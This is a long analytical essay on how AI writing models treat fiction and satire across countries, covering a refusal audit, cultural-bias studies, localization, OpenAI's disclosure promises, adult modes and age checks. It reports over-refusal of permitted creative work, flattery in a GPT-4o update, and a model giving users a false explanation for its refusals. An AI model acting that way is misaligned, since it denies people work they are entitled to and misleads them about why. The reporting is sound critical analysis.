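Anthropic's constitution has a better method for such cases, in which Claude imagines everyone who might plausibly send a given message and chooses the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Most people who describe a plot, a theatre and a narrator whom the audience should despise are writing a play. The few who are not could find real Nazi speeches in a library. The model should therefore write the monologue but refuse additions that would be useful only outside the theatre, such as a real synagogue's address.

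### From the written rule to the actual answer

Reading the rules is a poor way to find out what a default suppresses, because models don't always follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) noted significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. Its example was an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's own rules prohibited such flattery. A model can also be stricter than its rules, and writers will notice this more.

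Users often can't tell which rule stopped them. *"I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy"* (Gao et al., 2025) examined the moderation policies of 14 generative AI tools and Reddit discussions by users of such tools. The policies covered a great deal but usually lacked detail on enforcement and appeals. Users reported that the filters stopped plenty of malicious material, but many were frustrated by mistaken blocks and the lack of help afterwards. People who post complaints on Reddit are not a representative sample of users, so the study can't show how often mistaken blocks happen.

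Tests by The Future of Free Speech, the think tank behind the ranking of six jurisdictions, show how quickly defaults can change. In early 2024 its researchers sent 140 prompts on controversial subjects to leading chatbots, which refused about 40% of them. Almost all the chatbots declined to write a post opposing transgender women taking part in women's sports, but most were willing to write one in favour. By 2025 flat refusals had become rare.

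National speech laws did not change nearly as much in that time, so the law can't have required most of the 2024 refusals, which were the developers' own choices. But the prompts mostly asked for opinions on disputed public questions, and greater openness on those does not show that the same models would now write an explicit love scene.

### The Oversight Board's audit

In the Oversight Board's audit of July 2026, the models refused requests for protest flyers and satirical limericks 14% of the time for permissive jurisdictions and 34% for restrictive ones. The audit also included five other prompts. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. Another asked for an argument that violence against the target was justified, and the last asked for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

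The prompts named four kinds of target in each of ten jurisdictions: a public office, a named person, an institution and the government in general. The permissive jurisdictions were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. All prompts were in English and sent from Australia. Each went to ten models, five times per model. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a response, and the rest failed for technical reasons. An automated classifier sorted the responses into refusals and compliance, and matched human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

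The gap between the two groups of jurisdictions appeared only in the flyers and limericks. The models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups. They refused requests involving violence 94% of the time for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones, which left little room for any gap. The violence figures are barely relevant to request C, because the targets in those requests were real authorities and half of the requests were for a serious argument for attacking them.

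For flyers and limericks, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions, after adjusting for differences between models, places and targets. The confidence interval is wide (2.8 to 27.1), probably because there were only ten jurisdictions, but even its lower end is a substantial effect.

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
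|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the text of the audit, which gives the split for the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, only in a chart. The text is more reliable than a separate table on Taiwan, which contradicts it in several rows. In the table, Gemini 3 Flash refuses 25% of requests about Taiwan, but according to the text it refused no requests about any place. The table's numbers fit the text if six row labels are in the wrong order, with the "Gemini 3 Flash" row belonging to DeepSeek-V3.

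A high overall refusal rate and a gap between the two groups are separate problems. GPT-5.2 treated both groups almost identically but refused nearly a quarter of the requests about each. Llama 4 Maverick fulfilled every request about the permissive group but refused nearly a third of those about the other. A developer that checked only for equal treatment would be satisfied with GPT-5.2, even though Llama would fulfill more of a satirist's requests overall. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast avoided both problems, at least on these prompts.

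National law can't explain the whole pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan but only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions. Taiwan does not actively punish criticism of its leaders, so the model wasn't reproducing Taiwanese law. It may have learned to treat anything connected with China as sensitive. If so, removing references to foreign laws from a behaviour policy would not be enough, because the model would still be cautious about the subject itself.

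The models' explanations could also mislead users. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested protest flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping. Some of its refusals included the claim that it did not make such material about any political leader. The Board found no sign of such a rule, but a user who had asked only about Xi would have had no reason to doubt the claim.

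The answers that models did give also differed. Both DeepSeek models always answered that there were no good reasons to protest against Chinese authorities. When models advised against protest in restrictive countries, 57% of their reasoning mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. Some of that advice may come from training on user safety. A warning about risk is sensible for someone planning to march in Bangkok but of little use to a poet in Brisbane.

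The exact percentages are only a rough guide. The audit used a handful of prompts in one language and tested the underlying models without the apps that most people use. It did not vary the user's location, so it can't show what a person in Thailand or Turkey would get. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, so the combined figures overstate how often they refuse satire. The models are also ageing. The one the audit calls Claude Sonnet 4 is version 4.5, from September 2025, and the results may not hold for its successors.

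The design would transfer easily to fiction. A developer could send request B many times, changing only the prophet (Muhammad, Jesus or Joseph Smith), and compare the results. If the model wrote two of the stories as requested but softened the third, it would be applying an unwritten blasphemy rule.

### Whose culture a default carries

Even a model that refuses nothing has habits that reflect particular cultures. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao et al., 2024) compared answers from five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. The models' answers most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as a person from a given country, their answers moved closer to the local ones for 71% to 81% of the countries and territories.

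Pourdavood (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4's values with those of 90 countries and found that naming the user's country had no detectable effect. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier study, because Tao's team asked the models to play a person from the country, while Pourdavood told the model only where the user lived. A model may be able to portray a Pakistani character's values without adopting them for every Pakistani user, which is roughly what a novelist would want.

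The null result can count for or against a single default. It is reassuring to an Ahmadi in Lahore who doesn't want the model to assume she shares the majority's beliefs. Someone who thinks the model's values are American would see it as evidence that the model imposes them on everybody. The study covers one older model, and that model's opinions on value questions are only indirect evidence about the stories it would write.

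*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment that is closer to creative work. In it, 118 people in India and the United States wrote short pieces about their own cultures, some with AI suggestions and some without. With the suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved towards American styles. The tool suggested pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite holiday. It refused nothing, so counting refusals would have missed the effect.

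### Equal treatment and the charge of exporting one culture

The best argument for a single default is that it treats people equally. Two adults who ask for the same story have the same claim to it, and neither chose the country they were born in. People whose governments or neighbours would silence them gain the most. If she can reach the model, a woman in Anhui who writes love stories about two men gets the same help as she would in Amsterdam.

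A single default is also easier to predict and check. Co-authors in Berlin and Mumbai can work on the same manuscript without finding that the model will edit chapter six for only one of them. An operator can test its app once, and outside researchers can hold the developer to one set of rules.

The effect on censorship is less clear. A company that has never built national versions has none ready when a government asks for one, and the government may hesitate to block a service that its own businesses use. But if the company gives in by changing its single default, the restriction applies to users everywhere, much as Yahoo's ban on most Nazi items applied far beyond France. A single default is therefore safer from censorship only if the company is willing to lose a market.

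A single worldwide default can export restrictions as well as permissiveness. Critics who object that it exports one culture to the rest of the world usually have in mind an American company that lets its model joke about things other societies hold sacred. But in 2011 Facebook closed the account of a French teacher who had posted Gustave Courbet's *L'Origine du monde*, a nude that hangs in the Musée d'Orsay in Paris. A model that tones down request A similarly restricts a German novelist, even though German law allows the scene. American law allows it too, so the restriction comes from corporate caution.

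For private drafts, a restrictive default burdens people more than a permissive one. A believer who dislikes stories like the one in request B can avoid them under a permissive default by not asking for one. A restrictive default makes the writer who wants such a story find another model, and the writer may never learn that the first one left anything out. This favours a permissive default for private drafts. The argument is weaker once strangers publish thousands of generated stories where the believer will come across them, but people make the decision to publish after the model has finished writing.

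The asymmetry doesn't resolve the complaint about pizza and Christmas, because nobody in that experiment asked for either. The solution is to separate what the model is allowed to write from how it fills in details the user leaves out. A developer can keep the model's permissions the same for everyone and still train it to take the setting, names and customs of a love story from the user's draft. If the user sends only one line, the model could ask where the lovers live instead of setting the story in Brooklyn by default.

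## Vary the behaviour by region

Localization means changing a model's behaviour for one country or region. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as setting an Urdu love story in Lahore instead of Brooklyn. It is disputed when it changes what the model refuses to write, so that novelists in Karachi and Ohio get different answers to request B, the comic story about a prophet.

### From a warning to withdrawal

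The least restrictive method is to add a notice. The model writes the comic story but warns a user in Karachi that Pakistani law can punish it with death. A notice takes almost no effort to add, and if the developer has the location wrong, the user only reads an irrelevant warning. But it won't satisfy a government that doesn't want the story written at all.

A regional system prompt goes further and might instruct the model not to write comedy about Muhammad for anyone in one country. A developer can write or withdraw such a prompt in an afternoon. But the model has to interpret it and may also avoid reverent poems about him. The prompt also has to name the content, since Pourdavood found that naming the user's country had no detectable effect on one model's values.

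Output filters are fairly cheap to run but imprecise when the forbidden material is rare. If 100 of every 100,000 stories requested in a country break its blasphemy law, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 95 forbidden stories and 999 lawful ones, so more than nine in ten of the blocked stories will be lawful. Devotional verse and historical novels would probably suffer most, because they share so much vocabulary with blasphemous satire.

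A separately trained version can learn a dialect and finer local distinctions. OpenAI makes such versions by training an existing model further, because building a new one for each country would cost too much, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). The developer has to test every version again at each release. If it sends 1,000 creative prompts five times each, it has 5,000 responses to check for a single default, but 250,000 for fifty regional versions. Restrictions learned in training can also spread to related subjects, and they are harder to remove than a line in a prompt.

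The most drastic method is to leave the market. Google did this in 2010, when it closed its censored Chinese search engine after four years. Withdrawal lets the company avoid taking part in censorship, but it also takes the model away from people with uncontroversial uses for it, such as help with a cookery book.

Determined users can get around all of these methods. Albergotti points out that people can trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, or run an open model on their own computer. Regional limits therefore mostly affect people who don't know how to avoid them or don't realise they exist.

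### Travellers, emigrants and books for readers abroad

Each method requires the developer to decide which country's rules apply to a user. The available signals often conflict, for example when a Berlin novelist spends a week in Lahore, a Pakistani novelist who has settled in Berlin writes in Urdu, or a London novelist's book will go on sale in Pakistan.

| Signal | Berliner visiting Lahore | Pakistani living in Berlin | Londoner selling in Pakistan |
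|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Pakistani rules | German rules | British rules |
| Country of the account | German rules | Pakistani rules, if the account is an old one | British rules |
| Language of the request | German rules | Pakistani rules | British rules |
| Stated place of publication | German rules | German rules, if the book is for sale there | Pakistani rules |

Language is the worst signal of the four. Using it would extend Pakistan's blasphemy law to Urdu speakers in Bradford and Toronto, some of whom left Pakistan because of that law. An internet address is better evidence of physical danger, since the Berliner in Lahore is within reach of the Pakistani police. But anyone can change it with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country.

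The less certain a developer is about a user's location, the less restrictive its method should be. If the developer is wrong about where a novelist is, a warning wastes a few seconds of the novelist's time, but a filter removes a lawful chapter.

### YouTube, Twitter and Netflix

Internet companies have been making these choices since long before chatbots. In September 2012 a trailer for *Innocence of Muslims*, an American film that insults Muhammad, set off deadly protests in several countries. YouTube decided that the video did not break its rules and left it up in most of the world. It blocked the video in India and Indonesia after officials objected on legal grounds, and in Egypt and Libya on its own initiative because of the violence.

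Pakistan wanted a block too, but YouTube had no Pakistani version at the time. The government therefore blocked all of YouTube, and Pakistanis lost lectures and music along with the trailer. The ban lasted until January 2016, when Google launched a local version. This restored access for millions of people, but Pakistan's telecommunications regulator announced that from then on it could ask Google to block offending material.

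Twitter tried to make its country blocks visible. From 2012 it could withhold a post in one country and show a grey box in its place, and it first used this power against a German neo-Nazi group. In May 2014 it withheld several posts in Pakistan that the regulator considered blasphemous. Twitter had put the requests in a public database, so Pakistani campaigners could see them and object. They would have found it much harder to get a silent block reversed. Twitter restored the posts in June, saying that the authorities had not supplied the clarification it needed.

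In its best-known case, Netflix withdrew an episode of *Patriot Act* in Saudi Arabia in late 2018 after the authorities cited a cybercrime law. In the satirical episode, the comedian Hasan Minhaj criticised Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Reed Hastings, who then led Netflix, later called the removal a troubling compromise that had let the company keep shows such as *Queer Eye* in the kingdom. Saudis could still watch the episode on YouTube, which limited the harm, but they would have lost access altogether if YouTube had made the same compromise.

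### One questionnaire, many age ratings

The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which several national and regional rating bodies set up in 2013, offers a less contentious model. A game or app developer fills in one questionnaire about violence, sex, language, drugs and gambling. Software converts the answers into a separate rating for each region, using the local body's standards. The same game can be rated suitable for twelve-year-olds in one region and only for older teenagers in another. The rating bodies can check and correct the results.

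A writing app could also separate the description of a work from the rule that applies to it. For request C, it could record that the scene is graphic, shows torture and has a human victim, then look up the local age limit. Changing a country's rule would not require retraining the model.

The method works because people in different countries can mostly agree on what a scene contains, even if they disagree about who should see it. They can agree on whether a scene shows torture, and largely on whether it shows sex. But in request B they disagree about whether the joke insults a prophet, so a questionnaire cannot record the answer as a neutral fact. Another difference is that age ratings only restrict who may see a work, while a blasphemy law bans it for everyone.

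### OpenAI's promise to disclose omissions

OpenAI's statement *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) allows localization to change language and tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". The company also promises that when ChatGPT omits information for legal reasons, it will tell users in each response what type of information it left out and why, without revealing the information itself. Added information will also be marked.

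The promise builds on the local-law clause in the *Model Spec* of October 2025. The clause has OpenAI's models follow local law only where doing so is consistent with the company's "red-line principles", which apply to every deployment. These principles rule out help with severe harms such as terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance, as well as uses that erode participation in civic processes. Even where the law requires changes, the model must not undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

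These commitments are not fully consistent. The 2025 text barred localization from overriding OpenAI's more binding rules, except for legal compliance, but the corresponding sentence in the 2026 statement has no such exception. Yet both allow omissions that the law requires, and leaving out a fact changes the balance of an answer. Disclosure usefully tells the reader that something is missing, but it doesn't restore the balance. Google's Chinese search engine had the same weakness, because it told users that some results were removed under local law but not which ones.

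It is also unclear whether a novelist using another company's writing app would get a notice. OpenAI makes its broader transparency commitments only for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, and merely encourages operators to follow them. But the duty to disclose legal omissions is also a system-level rule, which operators cannot override.

### The promise applied to request B

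If OpenAI decided that ChatGPT must follow section 295-C, Pakistan's law on insulting the Prophet, when used there, the promise would work well for an outright refusal. ChatGPT would tell the novelist in Karachi that it had left out a comic story about Muhammad because Pakistani law forbids it, which is accurate and warns the novelist of the danger.

A softened story is harder to label because the model leaves the jokes out as it writes, rather than cutting them from a finished draft. It could report that it had avoided humour about the Prophet's conduct only if it could identify what it had done and why. It may not be able to, since some of the models tested in the Oversight Board's audit gave misleading explanations for their refusals. A filter that applies a numbered rule can automatically attach an accurate notice, but a habit learned in training leaves no record of which rule was applied.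 The promise will therefore be easiest to keep with prompts and filters and hardest with a separately trained version.

The promise also covers only omissions that the law requires beyond OpenAI's own limits. If the model makes the prophet less funny out of general caution, it does not have to notify the user. A user who sees no notice therefore cannot be sure that the story is complete.

Small additions raise a similar problem. A localized model might write "peace be upon him" after each mention of Muhammad, as many Muslims do. That could count as tone, which localization may change freely, or as added material, which the model must disclose. In a comic novel, the phrase would change the narrator's voice, so the model should tell the novelist.

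A notice can also endanger the user, because it leaves a record in the chat history that the request broke a blasphemy law, and anyone who picks up the phone can read it. A developer that shows such notices in Pakistan should let users delete them easily and not keep a separate list of who triggered them.

Whether OpenAI should apply section 295-C at all is still an open question. The company calls human rights "paramount", which is a reason not to apply it. But its specific red lines do not mention artistic expression, and it does not commit to applying the three-part test to local laws. A law that fails the test could still shape the model's answers, as long as users were told.

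### Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI's first localized version of ChatGPT was for students in Estonia, and it follows local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI says ChatGPT's education version reached more than 30,000 students, educators and researchers there in its first year. The localized version is a good example of adding local knowledge, but it provides little evidence about how the company will handle censorship.

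A planned version for the United Arab Emirates is a much harder test. On the day OpenAI published its statement, Albergotti reported that the company was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a ChatGPT for the country's government. The model would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the model's political line would be consistent with the monarchy's.

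That hope conflicts with OpenAI's rule that localization may not change the balance of facts. But OpenAI made that rule for products it offers directly to consumers, so a government tool may fall outside it. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law prohibits content. This arrangement is better than replacing the global version as long as people can choose between the two, which civil servants and pupils can't do if they have to use the official version.

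The government version does not seem to have launched yet, but the partnership has grown. In November 2026 OpenAI and a G42 subsidiary signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government, businesses and schools (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Schools matter most for creative work, because a pupil who writes a satirical sketch on a school account may not know that another version would have helped more.

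A regional service can also offer less than the global one for purely technical reasons. OpenAI lets Emirati businesses have their requests processed inside the country, but Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* noted that the option supported only GPT-5.2 and lacked image generation. These limits have nothing to do with censorship, although a user might mistake them for it.

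### SafeWorld and the difficulty of following local rules

Even a developer that wants to follow local norms may find that its model can't do so reliably. Yin, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *SAFEWORLD* (2024) with 2,342 questions based on laws and customs from 50 countries. They had GPT-4-turbo list 100 rules for each country, then had other software and human annotators check them. One custom is that a green hat, a harmless gift in many places, is an insult in China.

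Each question called for one of four kinds of response:

- pointing out a local rule that the user's plan would break;
- covering several countries where the plan could cause trouble, if the user had named none;
- declining, for example when asked to impose one group's rules on another;
- simply answering, because nothing was wrong.

The researchers measured how often a model chose the right kind of response. They also checked how many of the relevant rules it mentioned and, of all the rules it mentioned, how many were relevant and how many could be confirmed online.

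They then trained Zephyr, a small open model, on 45,746 pairs of responses to make the good response in each pair more likely and the bad one less likely. The bad response either was the wrong kind of response or cited a false rule.

| Model | Right kind of response | Relevant rules mentioned | Mentioned rules that were relevant | Mentioned rules confirmed online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 28.5% | 38.0% | 16.2% | 61.7% |
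| GPT-4-turbo, told in its system prompt to consider regional differences | 27.7% | 42.0% | 16.3% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo, given the correct rules | 33.2% | 50.7% | 34.7% | 56.8% |
| Zephyr before this training | 27.8% | 16.7% | 8.8% | 52.1% |
| Zephyr after this training | 47.3% | 52.1% | 14.9% | 62.8% |

GPT-4-turbo barely beat the 25% accuracy expected from picking evenly at random among the four kinds of response. Instructions in the system prompt hardly helped. Even when given the correct rule, the model chose the right kind of response only a third of the time. Training helped much more, but Yin and colleagues overstate the result when they describe their model as best on every measure, because GPT-4-turbo was still slightly better at mentioning only relevant rules.

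All these models are now old, and their successors may do much better. CROSS, a 2025 test by some of the same researchers, adds pictures and covers 16 countries. The best model scored about 62% for recognising the relevant norm but only about 38% for giving advice that complied with it. Knowing a local rule and acting on it appear to be separate skills, so a developer has to test both.

SafeWorld is also a doubtful guide for fiction. It tests everyday advice, whereas a character in a novel may give someone a green hat as a deliberate insult. More importantly, it rewards a model for respecting a country's rules whether or not those rules are legitimate. It also treats some comparisons between legal systems as questions a model should decline, although a satirist choosing where to publish needs that comparison.

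### Self-government, access and complicity

Supporters of regional versions can appeal to self-government, arguing for example that the model should follow Germany's ban on Nazi symbols within Germany. Regional versions also keep each country's law from governing users elsewhere, whereas a strictest-law default would apply the most restrictive country's law to everyone. They often preserve access too, because a government that can get one kind of story withheld has less reason to block the whole model. A novelist in Karachi could then still use the model for most of her work, which has nothing to do with blasphemy.

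Self-government is a poor defence of the planned Emirati version. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the company's programme for national partnerships as "rooted in democratic values", but its first partner is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. Emiratis have had no vote on whether a chatbot should repeat the monarchy's political line, so a company that builds that line into a model serves the rulers and can't claim to defer to the people.

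Critics also object that localization makes the company complicit in censorship. A localized model spares the censor the work of finding and blocking a book by stopping it from being written. This mainly affects minorities, who also have the least chance of changing the law, such as an Ahmadi writing about her own faith in Pakistan or a gay novelist in a country that bans "promotion" of homosexuality. Once a company has built a regional filter, it can easily add another forbidden subject, which makes the government's next demand harder to resist.

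Supporters can reply that refusing to localize could leave the same people with no model at all. This has to be checked country by country. Pakistan blocked YouTube for more than three years, so the threat of a block is credible there. It is much less credible in the UAE, which has just signed up for five years.

The access argument is strongest for a narrow limit that the law clearly requires and that the user can see. It is much weaker for a model trained to favour a government's views, because the user keeps access to a less trustworthy model and may not know it. An Emirati playwright who is told that one scene is missing can work around the omission, but if the model makes every minister in her play wise and honest without telling her, she has to notice the change before she can correct it.

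## Let users choose within limits

The Emirati playwright could correct her play more easily if the model's restrictions were visible settings that she could change. A writing app could offer at least four such settings, one for each test request.

| Setting | Low | High | Limit that no user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual explicitness (request A) | The scene ends at the bedroom door | The scene describes the sex | No minors, and no real people without their consent |
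| Religious satire (B) | Affectionate teasing | Harsh mockery | No incitement against believers |
| Gore (C) | The reader hears a scream | The reader sees the wound | No threats against a real person |
| Slurs in dialogue (D) | The narrator's hatred is clear without slurs | The narrator uses the slurs | No recruitment material or real targets |

*Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, proposes three layers of control over a model. Governments and international bodies set limits that nobody can opt out of, the company supplying the model adds its own rules, and users adjust whatever remains. In a writing app, the app's operator forms another layer between the company and the user. The operator of a homework app, for example, could lock the gore setting at its lowest level.

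The order is sensible, but a developer still has to decide which laws should bind its model. Read literally, the order puts all national law in the top tier, so Pakistan's section 295-C would rank alongside the ban on sexualised depictions of minors.

### Taste, crime and other people's reading

A setting works well when people want different things for themselves. If one horror reader wants a wound described in detail and another doesn't, each can have the version they prefer without affecting the other.

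Under criminal law, a reader's consent seldom makes an illegal text legal. The Los Angeles bookseller in *Kaplan* was convicted even though the law assumed a willing adult buyer, and the makers of Alien Chat went to prison even though members had steered their own chats. An operator in Tokyo can't avoid Japan's obscenity law by adding a setting that lets users opt in to explicit text.

Settings also do little for people who object to a work's existence. A devout Muslim in Leeds can turn off religious satire and never receive a joke about the Prophet by accident, but her setting doesn't stop a stranger in Bristol from writing such jokes. A setting doesn't help a woman whose face appears in a sexual image made by a stranger either, but she has a much stronger claim to a fixed limit because the image uses her likeness without her consent, while the joke doesn't interfere with the believer's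 own life or worship.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI came close to offering the setting that request A needs. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT. The investor Mark Cuban objected that he didn't see how OpenAI could keep minors out. In response to critics, Altman compared the plan to age limits on R-rated films and wrote that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

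The company planned to launch the mode that December, then postponed it to early 2026. In January its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get past the checks. In March OpenAI delayed the mode again, citing higher priorities (TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*), and later that month shelved it indefinitely.

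The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons for the decision. Some investors thought an erotic mode would earn too little to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation, and some employees couldn't see how it served the company's mission. Engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content, and when they added such content to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Age prediction also had an error rate of about 10% in internal tests.

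The mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT still applied its existing restrictions to requests for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI has said it wants to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, Android Authority reported in *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

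The worry about attachment mainly concerns chatbots that play the user's lover, and applies much less to request A, in which two invented characters sleep together in chapter nine. OpenAI could allow that scene and still forbid erotic role-play with the user. Users could get around this rule by writing themselves into a novel, but a developer can at least look for a plot, a manuscript and characters other than the user.

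### Grok's settings and ChatGPT for Teens

Grok's makers took the opposite approach. The chatbot has had modes named "Spicy" and "Unhinged", and Elon Musk has used R-rated films as the standard for what Grok may show, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). SpaceXSI, the SpaceX company that now runs Grok, warns in its *Terms of Service* (2026) that some features, settings and prompts may lead to sexual situations, crude humour or violence. People aged 13 to 17 may use the service with a parent's permission.

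SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets the outer limits for Grok. It bars users from sexualising children and undressing real people, but has no general ban on sex between fictional adults. It also forbids attempts to generate anything illegal "in the relevant jurisdiction", so a novelist in Karachi who sends request B breaks the rules whatever her settings.

These limits have not held well. In January 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media rated Grok's risk "unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), partly because of poor age verification. In November Virginia and Oregon sued over sexualised images of real people, including teenagers (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). The states allege that the company built "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to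 produce nudity*, 2026). No court has ruled on that claim.

OpenAI has meanwhile built the stricter half of an age-based system. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) explains that the system automatically places users in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if it estimates that they are under 18. That version limits explicit sexual and graphic content, and the chatbot must not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. The rule on romantic language is about the chatbot's relationship with the teenager, but if the model applies it too broadly, a sixteen-year-old may struggle to get help with a love poem.

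In October, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Sorting users by age is evidently not enough, because the model also has to behave differently for different age groups.

In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI wrote that estimating age would let it "treat adults like adults". So far, it has used the estimates to restrict content for users who seem young, but not to allow erotica for users who seem old enough.

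### When the law requires an age check

Age assurance is any method of estimating a user's age or verifying that the user is an adult. A company can ask for a birth date, infer age from behaviour, estimate it from a selfie, or check an identity document. Each method makes lying harder than the one before it but collects more personal information.

American states can require age checks for sexual material. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law covering commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must check visitors' ages using a government-issued identity document or transactional data. Violations can cost up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get access. At least 21 other states had similar laws when the Court ruled.

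The justices disagreed about how closely to examine the law. Texas may not stop adults from seeing material that is obscene only for minors. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that single out speech by its content, Texas would have had to show that no less restrictive measure would work. The majority reasoned that the power to keep children from this material includes the power to check everyone's age, so the burden on adults was incidental. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, wrote that a law directly burdens adults' speech if they must give something up to read it. She would have used strict scrutiny, although she thought the law might survive it.

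Kagan's objection is stronger for a writing app than for a shop, because a shop assistant glances at a driving licence and forgets it, while an app may link a verified identity to every draft its user writes.

The Texas law probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot, since far less than a third of the chatbot's output is likely to be sexual, though nobody has settled how to count pages that a model writes on demand. The law is more likely to cover an app devoted to erotica, and guessing a user's age from behaviour is not one of the verification methods it lists. The ruling does not clearly give states power to regulate gore. The Harvard Law Review's commentary, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, argues that the ruling's reasoning applies only to speech that is protected for adults but not for minors, and *Brown* held that violent games are not in that category. An age check for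 request C in the United States would therefore be the developer's choice.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires "highly effective" age checks for pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, accepts methods such as facial age estimation and matching a face to photo identification, but not a user's own statement of their age. The Act as passed exempts pornography that consists only of text, so the prose version of request A would not require age checks, but an illustrated version might.

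Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms open to minors must protect them, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend age verification for pornography. These measures suit sites that spread users' posts to the public better than they suit a private conversation with a model. German law is stricter about prose because it lets providers offer pornography online only to a closed group of verified adults, and a written text can count as pornography.

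### How many people an age check gets wrong

The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, a more specific figure than the 10% error rate. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people. The report doesn't say how often the system misclassifies adults as minors, and without that rate nobody can judge how much the system burdens adults.

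Suppose an app has a million users, 10% of them minors. The system misses 12% of the minors and, we assume, wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It lets through 100,000 × 0.12 = 12,000 minors and blocks 900,000 × 0.05 = 45,000 adults. The developer can adjust the system to catch more minors, but only by wrongly flagging more adults. The other two rows illustrate this tradeoff with assumed rates.

| Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors let through | Adults blocked | Adults as a share of everyone restricted |
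|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5% | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| 6% | 10% | 6,000 | 90,000 | 49% |
| 2% | 20% | 2,000 | 180,000 | 65% |

Going from the top row to the bottom row keeps out 10,000 more minors but blocks 135,000 more adults. Because adults are the large majority, even a small error rate among them blocks many people. The number of minors let through is an upper limit on the number harmed, since some would never switch explicit content on.

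OpenAI gives people the under-18 version if its system isn't confident about their age, according to Axios' *OpenAI is building a ChatGPT for teens* (2025). Adults soon complained that they had been put in teen mode and that proving their age invaded their privacy (TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*). They can leave teen mode by taking a selfie for Persona, an outside verification company, as TestingCatalog explains. If half of the 45,000 blocked adults in the top row did so, the other 22,500 would still have the under-18 version.

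The acceptable error rate depends on what the check restricts. A developer might tolerate a 12% miss rate for a torture scene that a teenager could find in a library book, but not for a chatbot that offers hours of sexual role-play.

### Training a model to follow a supplied policy

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to make one model strict for one user and permissive for the next without the retraining that gave OpenAI trouble. The model receives a written safety policy along with the request. The policy might allow graphic violence but no sexual content.

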